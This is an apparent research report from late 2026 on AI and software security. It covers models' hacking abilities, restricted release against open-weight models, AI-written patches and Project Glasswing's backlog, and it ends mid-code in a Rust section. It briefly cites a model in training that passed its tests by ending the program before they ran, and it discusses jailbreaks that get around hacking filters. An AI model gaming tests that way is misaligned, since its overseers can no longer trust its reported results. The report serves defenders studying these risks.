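AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every 8 months, or not quite threefold growth a year.

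Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process on each task. AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or a single jump. AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks, and experts differ in speed. But the 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one earlier model is left out, and data on general software tasks from the evaluation group METR gives a similar estimate of 4.2 months.

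### What restricted release buys defenders

A developer can restrict a powerful model to chosen users, an approach that IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls "differential access" in describing Project Glasswing. The developer can also sell the model widely with safeguards that block attacks. In both cases the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor customers, ban them and improve the safeguards.

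These safeguards work fairly well. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 failed every ExploitGym task, usually because the filters stopped it before it took any action. Determined users look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around such filters. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through, but each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

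Restricting one model does not stop competitors from building another. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and matched that model's first score on The Last Ones, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Competitors can keep safeguards on their models, but defenders lose that protection when somebody releases an open-weight model of similar strength, because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved.

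AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives examples of how long open-weight models take to match frontier models at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On The Last Ones, a test of attacking a network, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind on The Last Ones. During most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

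If open models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, between August and November of that year. That is probably too early, because the examples all involve models from before the April jump, and AISI warns that they do not show whether open models will repeat that jump. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, and open models follow the trend four to seven months behind, they would match it between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months widens the range to between November 2026 and December 2027. GLM-5.1's 4 exploits in ExploitGym, compared with Mythos Preview's 157, also suggest a longer lag.

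Restricting the release of Mythos Preview therefore probably gave defenders about a year, most of which has passed. For the models that beat Zero Energy, a lag of 4 to 14 months from AISI's December report would end between April 2027 and February 2028. Attacks could also become much cheaper after that. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far.

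### Which abilities have already arrived

AI models already find serious vulnerabilities in products that people use every day, though nobody knows what share they miss. Their ability to write exploits is only partly mature. The FreeBSD exploit worked on real software, and the best models can exploit many known flaws, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 39 per cent on recent flaws falls short of the standard for maturity.

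Models have taken over hardened networks only in tests without defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that they have also reached real systems, including during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. No test has yet shown a model running a long campaign by itself. This makes the patch gap the most pressing danger for defenders, because an attacker who has the patch can use it to locate the flaw and only needs to exploit it.

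## Can AI repair flaws as fast as it finds them?

AI can't yet repair flaws as fast as it finds them, especially in open-source projects that volunteers maintain. An AI system can write a plausible patch in under an hour, but many of these patches are wrong in ways that automatic tests miss, so somebody who knows the program still has to check each one. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic's list of suspected flaws in open-source code grew about 28 times as fast as the number that maintainers had fixed.

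A repair usually takes nine steps. Projects sometimes change the order, and a company that repairs its own code can skip disclosure.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Search the code for suspected flaws | AI |
| Reproduce | Build an input that triggers the flaw | AI, for most flaws |
| Remove duplicates | Recognise reports of the same mistake | AI, with frequent errors |
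| Rate severity | Judge how much harm an attacker could do | AI first, then people who know how the software is used |
| Write a patch | Change the code | AI or maintainers |
| Test | Check that the patch closes the flaw and breaks nothing | AI and test tools, which miss many bad patches |
| Disclose | Tell the maintainer privately | Security firms and AI developers |
| Review | Decide whether to accept the change | Maintainers |
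| Release | Publish a corrected version | Maintainers |

### DARPA's test of the early steps

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was the largest public test of the steps before disclosure. Seven teams reached its final in August 2025, each with a system that had to find and patch flaws for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that every team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and none spent it all. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 real open-source programs, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. Most of the flaws were new but modelled on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in their training data.

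Most of the systems ran fuzzers while language models read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote short scripts to generate inputs that would reach them. When Zhang and colleagues later ran fuzzing alone, it triggered 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often has to follow a complex format before the program will process it. A language model can work out the format from the source code and produce, for example, a valid PDF with an embedded form.

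The triggering input proves that the flaw exists and gives the patching stage a test for its fix. Before patching, the systems compared crash records to remove duplicates. Cruder methods treated five separate overflows in the proxy program shadowsocks as a single flaw, because all five were in one long function and differed only in their line numbers.

To patch a flaw, a language model diagnosed the cause and wrote a change. The system then rebuilt the program, reran it on the input that had triggered the flaw, and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model received the error and tried again.

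DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and the teams spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later put these totals at 25 and 12.

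The $152 does not include maintainers' time. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy, since a single simple patching agent could correctly repair about half of them. Much of the gap between the teams came from crashes rather than skill. Wireshark's compiled test programs filled about a terabyte of disk space, which probably disabled two of the leading systems. A small project would need a cluster of machines to run one of these systems and someone to maintain it.

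### How often AI-written patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents, along with the triggering inputs and crash reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws, but experts who read them judged only 33 to be correct. The other agent passed the checks on 57 flaws and was right on 31. So 38 per cent of Claude Code's apparent successes were wrong, as were 46 per cent of the other agent's. Claude Code's whole run cost about $120, and checking its patches by hand took a person-week.

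Some of the bad patches hid the symptom without fixing the flaw. When a loop never ended, agents often added an arbitrary limit on the number of rounds and left the faulty logic in place. Other patches blocked only the route to the flaw that the triggering input had used, leaving other routes open. Several changed what the program did. One patch for a file-compression library, for example, rewrote the links inside an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. A few patches introduced new mistakes, such as a memory leak. The agents also failed on Wireshark because they could not tell which packet lengths the program had already verified and which were unchecked values from the sender.

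The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, with 16 and 21 per cent of their patches wrong. Teams with accurate patches tended to test each patch against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzz the repaired program for a few minutes, or have a language model criticise the patch before submission.

These results come from 2025 models, but newer agents have the same weakness. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark from September, tests agents on 213 patching tasks from 32 real projects. When each patch was tested against a single input that had triggered the flaw, the best three agents passed more than 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers used fuzzing to generate more triggering inputs, the pass rate fell to between 75 and 82 per cent. It fell to roughly 50 per cent when they also checked that the program still behaved as intended. Testing with one input therefore overstates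 the success rate by nearly a factor of two.

*Why LLMs Fail* (March 2026) reports a still lower rate, with 79 of 319 AI-written patches (25 per cent) fully correct. Another 10 per cent kept the program working but left it insecure, and these are the patches a hurried reviewer is most likely to approve. Only one patch was nearly right, which suggests that a reviewer who rejects an AI patch will usually have to start again rather than correct it.

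Passing tests is also a poor goal to give a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a model in training that was asked to make all of a program's tests pass and learned to end the program before the tests ran. An incomplete security patch can do more harm, because it closes the report and shows attackers where to look while the flaw is still there.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer

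The companies that sell these tools still have a person review patches before release. Google announced in August 2025 that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had reported a first batch of 20 in open-source programs. CodeMender, which came out two months later, also writes the repairs, using Google's Gemini models with static and dynamic analysis. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the launch that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes during the research phase. Google Cloud now sells CodeMender as a service. It builds a working exploit for each suspected flaw, so that customers can fix the exploitable ones first, and then proposes a tested patch.

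Google has made the same change in OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that each finding makes more work for maintainers, who must write the fix themselves. In July 2026 they announced that the service would start supplying patches too.

OpenAI introduced a similar agent, Aardvark, in October 2025 and later renamed it Codex Security. It tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, then proposes a patch for a person to review. In OpenAI's own tests, Aardvark found 92 per cent of known and planted flaws, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of its patches.

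Anthropic's equivalent for companies, Claude Security, has used the newer Claude Mythos 5 for its scans since August 2026. It suggests fixes, and SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve each one before deployment.

### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Anthropic's own scans of open-source code, part of Project Glasswing, provide the best evidence on the later steps. The company's models produce candidates, which are suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Six outside security firms then try to reproduce some of these, mostly the ones that look serious, and write reports on those that are real. Maintainers who want reports sooner can ask for unchecked ones, which by November made up 63 per cent of all the reports Anthropic had sent.

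The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Real flaws among those reviewed | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
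| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The counts for serious flaws in May also fell at each stage from discovery to patch. Claude rated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as Claude had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them.

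The flaws now public include two in Dnsmasq, the router program that had a single main maintainer in 2017. Another, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website.

Maintainers have not sped up. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches in early September. Maintainers fixed three to four flaws a day both before and after that date, while the models went from finding about 30 new candidates a day to about 200. The share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 per cent. In November, they had yet to fix 4,458 of the flaws reported to them. Fixing all of these would take three to four years at the current pace, although maintainers will decline to fix some. More than 32,000 other candidates had not reached them, and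 an unknown number of those are duplicates or false alarms.

### Is that a failure?

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts only 217 fixes by 2 November, 15 more than in September, and calls this "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity took the number from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

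The dashboard, however, counted 629 patches on the same day. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard counted 421 patches and the ledger listed 202, and he suspected that nobody was checking the ledger properly. His own research suggests that the ledger's lower number is wrong. He traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice as many as the fixes in the ledger, and projects normally publish a CVE when they have a fix. Even 629 patches is only 12 per cent of the reports sent.

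Duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 in September to about 1,670 in November. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. The jump therefore mostly shows that Anthropic was slow to notice when its models had found the same flaw twice, and that the 37,966 candidates represent fewer separate flaws than the number implies. Garrity also cites the jump, as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic waits to report them. He did find 18 cases in which a project had fixed the flaw before Anthropic's report arrived.

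He has a stronger case when he questions the 94 per cent of reviewed findings that Anthropic counts as real. That share includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the code. It clearly shows that the models find genuine mistakes, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a maintainer will think the report worth having.

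Severity ratings have the same problem. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The outside firms agreed with Claude more often, on 88 per cent of the findings they rated, but they upheld only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. Maintainers know which parts of a program people expose to the internet, and the source code alone often does not show this.

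VulnCheck also makes a weaker argument, based on attackers having exploited only 2 of the 442 CVEs. Garrity reads this as evidence that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the number could also be low because maintainers heard about the flaws first and repaired them in time.

The security writer Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he said that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company's refusal to release details was a big problem. The ledger partly addresses this. For each entry, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details, and releases the details when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the company has not altered the details since publishing it. But a hash cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, and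 four-fifths of the candidates have no entry.

Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were still within the 90 days its policy allows before publication. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic's count was probably too low. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system, and said some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

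The first reason no longer applies, because the 90 days for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May ended on 20 August. Even if all 421 patches on the dashboard in early September were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of the flaws reported. Unannounced fixes might raise that share somewhat, but the third reason, a shortage of people, must explain most of the gap.

Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the first three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a model weaker than Mythos Preview. That is about 100 a day, or roughly 30 times the open-source rate. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic says companies are faster because their own engineers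 can change the code at once, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison favors the companies a little, because Anthropic does not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or whether anyone checked the patches for the subtle errors that experts found in AI-written code.

### How maintainers are coping

According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November and had examined 34 of them. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on the other nine.

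Mythos Preview had earlier found only one minor flaw in curl, but curl is an unusually hard target, and reports to other projects seem to be better. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that penetration testers examined 97 findings, from 48 projects, that an early version of Anthropic's scanner had rated serious. They judged one invalid and 11 real but already known or repeated, and Anthropic said that the other 85 met its standard for disclosure. However, testers may be readier than maintainers to call something a vulnerability. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that AI reports were "appalling" 18 months earlier but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

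A good report still takes up a maintainer's time. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some projects have responded by pausing work on security reports. Curl did so in the summer of 2026, and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed its example from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software and that the foundation wanted to show them that taking a break was acceptable. Its team watched for emergencies, and none came. The foundation published no CVEs during the break, yet September was still its busiest month so far, with 34. By late October it had published 146 in 2026, compared with three in all of 2025.

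A pause helps volunteers keep going, but it delays repairs, and attackers do not have to observe it. Even so, the foundation expects to arrange another around the end of the year.

Anthropic responded to its shortage of reviewers by opening OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, on 8 October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000. Projects that join receive the model's reports without human review, along with a suggested fix where one is available. These reports carry no 90-day deadline unless Anthropic later validates them, and a project can leave at any time.

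The service removes a delay at Anthropic by having maintainers check the findings. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and says the service is for those that keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It will therefore help well-staffed projects such as OpenSSL the most, and do little for the neglected libraries that worry Bradley and Sastry.

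Funding for those libraries has started to arrive, mostly as computing power. In August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. TNW (2026) reports that the grants will pay for patching widely used projects, automating that work, and developing designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Credits can produce more patches, but a project that lacks reviewers also needs money to pay people to review them.

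The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, has tried to reduce the work that each report creates. In August, it scanned 230 of its repositories with Mythos 5 over three days. Beforehand, it asked projects to write a threat model, which describes which parts of the software matter, whom it trusts and which risks it leaves to the people who run it. Volunteers from 75 projects did so, covering more than 180 repositories, and the foundation's security team checked every threat model. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI no longer spent effort rediscovering the project's deliberate choices. They also produced fewer reports that a maintainer would have thrown away.

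Each critical finding came with a draft patch that had already been through a separate review. The foundation ranked the reports by how people actually deploy the software, so that volunteers would not spend time on a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches. Each project still decides whether a finding matters and when to fix it.

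## Do security flaws run out if enough of them are fixed?

People can exhaust the flaws that one search method can find. But nobody has yet shown that a large program runs out of flaws altogether, because its developers keep adding code and search methods keep improving. The question matters most for AI-assisted patching, because patching removes flaws one at a time.

In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If a program has only a few, each repair removes a good part of what attackers could use, but if it has thousands, they can use another one. That year Dan Geer of In-Q-Tel, the US intelligence agencies' investment fund, proposed that the government buy every vulnerability on the market and publish it. He accepted that this made sense only if vulnerabilities were sparse.

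### What the older studies found

The dispute predates those terms. Rescorla tried to settle it with data in the 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He reasoned that if a program starts with N flaws and searchers find a constant share b of the remaining ones each month, monthly discoveries should fall along the curve N × b × e^(−bt), where t is the program's age in months. If discoveries do not fall, the supply of flaws is effectively infinite.

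He used ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, as it stood in May 2003. First he fitted trend lines to the discoveries in four operating system releases, among them Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, and found no statistically significant fall. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. Pooling all 1,391 flaws he could date produced a falling curve with a half-life of just under three years, but he warned that the pooled data exaggerated the fall because newer programs could not yet have any old flaws to find. Severe flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

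The main weakness of Rescorla's study is that he could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws. A steady count of flaws found could mean that the stock was not shrinking, or that it was shrinking while more people searched. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

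Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, got a clearer answer by tracing one project's code line by line. They studied 15 versions of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, spanning seven and a half years. In the final version, 61 per cent of the code had not changed since the start of the study, and 62 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities dated from before the study began. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were declining. The decline was slow, as the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and it started later than Ozment (2005) had calculated from less data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*.

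Later work mostly supports them. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Both projects have active security teams, however, and may not be typical. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no general trend in security bugs across a broader sample of projects, although they rose or fell strongly in some.

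A low count of known vulnerabilities can also be misleading. OpenSSL, the encryption library, had few before the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 brought it money and attention. By the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The count rose because people had started looking, not because the code had become worse.

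All these studies measured the flaws that people could find with the tools of their time. Rescorla suspected that programs contain some obvious flaws, which several people find, and a large remainder that hardly shrinks. AI models have since found some of those remaining flaws. Examples in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* include a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old one in Firefox, which Mozilla and outside researchers had fuzzed for years.

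### Would an attacker find the same flaw?

Fixing a flaw is valuable if an attacker was about to find it, even if the program has thousands of others. Rediscovery is the chance that a second party independently finds a flaw someone already knows about.

Rescorla made it the centre of his argument. When a finder publishes a flaw along with its fix, attackers learn of it too, and break into machines whose owners have not yet updated. Call the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the finder stays silent, there is a probability p that an attacker finds the flaw anyway. That attacker would first exploit it in secret, at a further cost C_priv, until defenders noticed and the public phase began. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

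p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the two costs are equal, p must be above one half. Rescorla believed it might be close to zero, in which case publishing flaws mostly helped attackers. The calculation changes if a company can repair a flaw without revealing it, but he thought this was generally impossible for open-source projects, where anyone can read the changes. On a mailing list that June, the programmer Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, replied that the question was open and needed more study.

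*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private stockpile of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used more than 4,300 published vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. The stockpile probably held flaws that were harder to find, and popular browsers attract many searchers who all report to the same place. If these yearly rates stayed constant, a flaw's chance of rediscovery would reach Rescorla's threshold of one half after about 12 years at RAND's rate and three to four years at the higher rates.

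Both estimates describe people, whose training and habits differ. Two copies of the same AI model, or two models trained on similar data, are likely to search in more similar ways. In 2026 there is some evidence of this, but none of it measures attackers directly. Duplicates were about 4 per cent of Anthropic's candidates by November, or 23 per cent of the entries in its public ledger by VulnCheck's count. VulnCheck takes them as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic counts only second copies of its own findings as duplicates, so the share that outsiders rediscovered is unclear.

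OpenAI's Codex Security independently identified vulnerable code matching four of six flaws that Dnsmasq later fixed, according to an OpenAI statement quoted on the forum Hacker News.

The Dnsmasq case is the closest example of two separate parties searching the same program, and its overlap of two-thirds is far above the estimates for human researchers. But Dnsmasq is one small program, and OpenAI chose to publicise the case. The true overlap for similar models is probably well above 20 per cent in heavily scanned code, though nobody has measured it properly.

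A high rediscovery rate reverses Rescorla's conclusion, because an attacker's model may soon find the same flaw that a defender's model finds today, perhaps within a month. Fixing flaws, and fixing them quickly, is then worth more. A backlog of known but unfixed flaws is also more dangerous, since attackers with a similar model could find many of them too.

### Ten flaws in an attacker's hands

Suppose an attacker holds 10 flaws drawn at random from a program, and defenders have fixed 70 per cent of all the program's flaws without knowing which ones the attacker holds. On average, three of the attacker's flaws still work. The chance that all 10 have been fixed is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent.

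| Share of all flaws repaired | Attacker's flaws that still work, on average | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The first 70 per cent of repairs barely hinder this attacker, and most of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points, which nearly shut the attacker out. The calculation is too pessimistic for a program like Firefox, where an attacker usually needs one flaw to get into an isolated process and another to get out. If the ten flaws are split evenly between these two kinds, repairing 70 per cent blocks the attack 31 per cent of the time, and repairing 90 per cent blocks it 83 per cent of the time.

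Neither side searches at random, though, because both find the easy flaws first. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, 700 easy and 300 hard, and the defenders have fixed 665 of the easy ones and 35 of the hard ones. That is still 70 per cent of all the flaws, but 95 per cent of the easy ones. If an attacker's ten flaws are all easy, the chance that all ten have been fixed is now 60 per cent, instead of the 3 per cent that random searching would give. If only two of the ten are hard, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

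Fixing only some flaws works well against attackers whose tools are no better than the defenders', but poorly against attackers with a better model. Each new generation of models makes some hard-to-find flaws easy to find, so defenders need to search again with the new models before attackers do.

### New code refills the stock

Repairs reduce the number of flaws in a program only while they outpace the new flaws that programmers add. Once the two rates balance, the number of flaws in the program equals the number added each year multiplied by the average number of years a flaw survives.

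Ozment and Schechter found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of new or altered code in each version of OpenBSD. At that density, the Linux kernel, which grows by about 2.4 million lines a year, would gain roughly 80 flaws a year. If each flaw survived for four years, the average lifetime in Rescorla's pooled data, the number of unfixed flaws would level off at about 320. If AI cut the average lifetime to three months, it would level off at about 20. The real numbers are certainly higher, because OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, the density counts only reported flaws, and the kernel's growth figure leaves out existing lines that programmers rewrite. At any density, the number of unfixed flaws falls in proportion to their average lifetime, but it reaches zero only if programmers stop adding new ones.

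AI also affects how many flaws programmers add. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested the early coding assistant GitHub Copilot on 89 tasks in which a vulnerability was easy to introduce, and about 40 per cent of the 1,689 programs it wrote contained one. In 2025 Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, tested more than 100 models on 80 similar tasks and found that 45 per cent of the results were insecure. These tests used tasks chosen to invite mistakes, had no human programmers for comparison and predate the models of 2026, so they do not show that AI-written code is now worse than code written by people. The volume of code is a firmer reason for concern. If a team uses AI to write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, it has to remove flaws three times as fast to keep the total from growing.

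The same models can check new code before anyone runs it. Mozilla said in its account of the Firefox work that it planned to scan each change as it enters the code, which would keep many flaws from reaching users.

### The Firefox counts

Firefox has the best public record of what happens when strong models search one program repeatedly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in it in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Firefox 148 included fixes for the 22. Firefox 150 then fixed 271 flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many. Programmers cannot have added that many in two months, so nearly all of them must have been there during the earlier search. The increase came partly from the model and partly from a system Mozilla had built to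 run many searches in parallel and test what they found.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It rates a flaw high if an ordinary action such as visiting a web page can trigger it, even if no one has built a working exploit. The April total of 423 also included 41 flaws reported by outsiders and 111 others that Mozilla found itself, about a third of them by older methods such as fuzzing. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

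| Period or release | Security fixes | How Mozilla counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21.5 a month on average | Each flaw separately |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month | Each flaw separately |
| April 2026 | 423 | Each flaw separately |
| Firefox 153 (21 July) | 63 entries | 60 single flaws, 3 bundles |
| Firefox 154 (18 August) | 58 entries | 54 single flaws, 4 bundles |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 | Each flaw separately |

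The 2025 average comes from Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The summer drop is mostly a result of how Mozilla counted flaws. Mozilla (2026) gave each bundle of internally found flaws in Firefox 153 a single CVE without stating how many flaws it contained, and did the same for Firefox 154. In April, three such bundles had contained 316 flaws. By version 158, Mozilla had begun to publish every flaw separately, according to a note in its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies need not assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

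April and Firefox 159 are therefore the fairest comparison. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 fixes in Firefox 159, which came out only two weeks after the previous version because Mozilla had sped up its releases in September. That is about 12 fixes a day, compared with 14 a day in April and fewer than one a day in 2025. The flaws were also about as severe, with 65 per cent rated high, compared with 66 per cent of the 271. Outsiders are still reporting many flaws too, accounting for roughly 60 of the single entries in Firefox 153 and 50 in Firefox 154, compared with 41 in the whole of April.

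A different model has also found many flaws that the spring searches missed. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model, had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that all 81 were high severity and that the model also showed 30 known problems to be more serious than Mozilla had thought. Some of the 81 may be in code written since April.

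These counts show that flaws do not run out quickly, but not whether fewer remain, because Mozilla kept increasing its search effort. Security repairs now take up 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). A better test would run the same model with the same budget on every release and check whether it finds fewer flaws each time.

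Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said of security flaws in April that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Two weeks later, his engineers wrote that they had not found all of the browser's hidden flaws, but they had seen one kind of attack stop working. Researchers had escaped Firefox's isolated processes several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates JavaScript uses to build objects. Mozilla locked these templates by default instead of fixing the flaws one by one. Its logs show that Mythos Preview tried this attack many times and failed.

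## Can AI move old code into memory-safe languages?

AI can now translate a large program into Rust in days, at least when its owners have unusually good ways to check the result. In May 2026, one engineer supervising AI agents moved Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, out of a memory-unsafe language in 11 days. Google's engineers ported a much smaller image library and compared the new version with the old on 30 million files. The neglected C libraries that Bradley and Sastry want to rewrite seldom come with checks like these. If such checks can be built, translation has a big advantage over patching, because it removes a whole class of flaws without anyone having to find them first.

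### How Rust prevents memory errors

In Rust, every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program frees the value's memory automatically. Other parts of the program can borrow the value by taking a reference to it, but the compiler allows either any number of references that only read or a single one that can also write. These four lines break that rule:

```rust
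let mut names = vec![String::from("Ann"), String::from("Bo")];
let first = &names[0];
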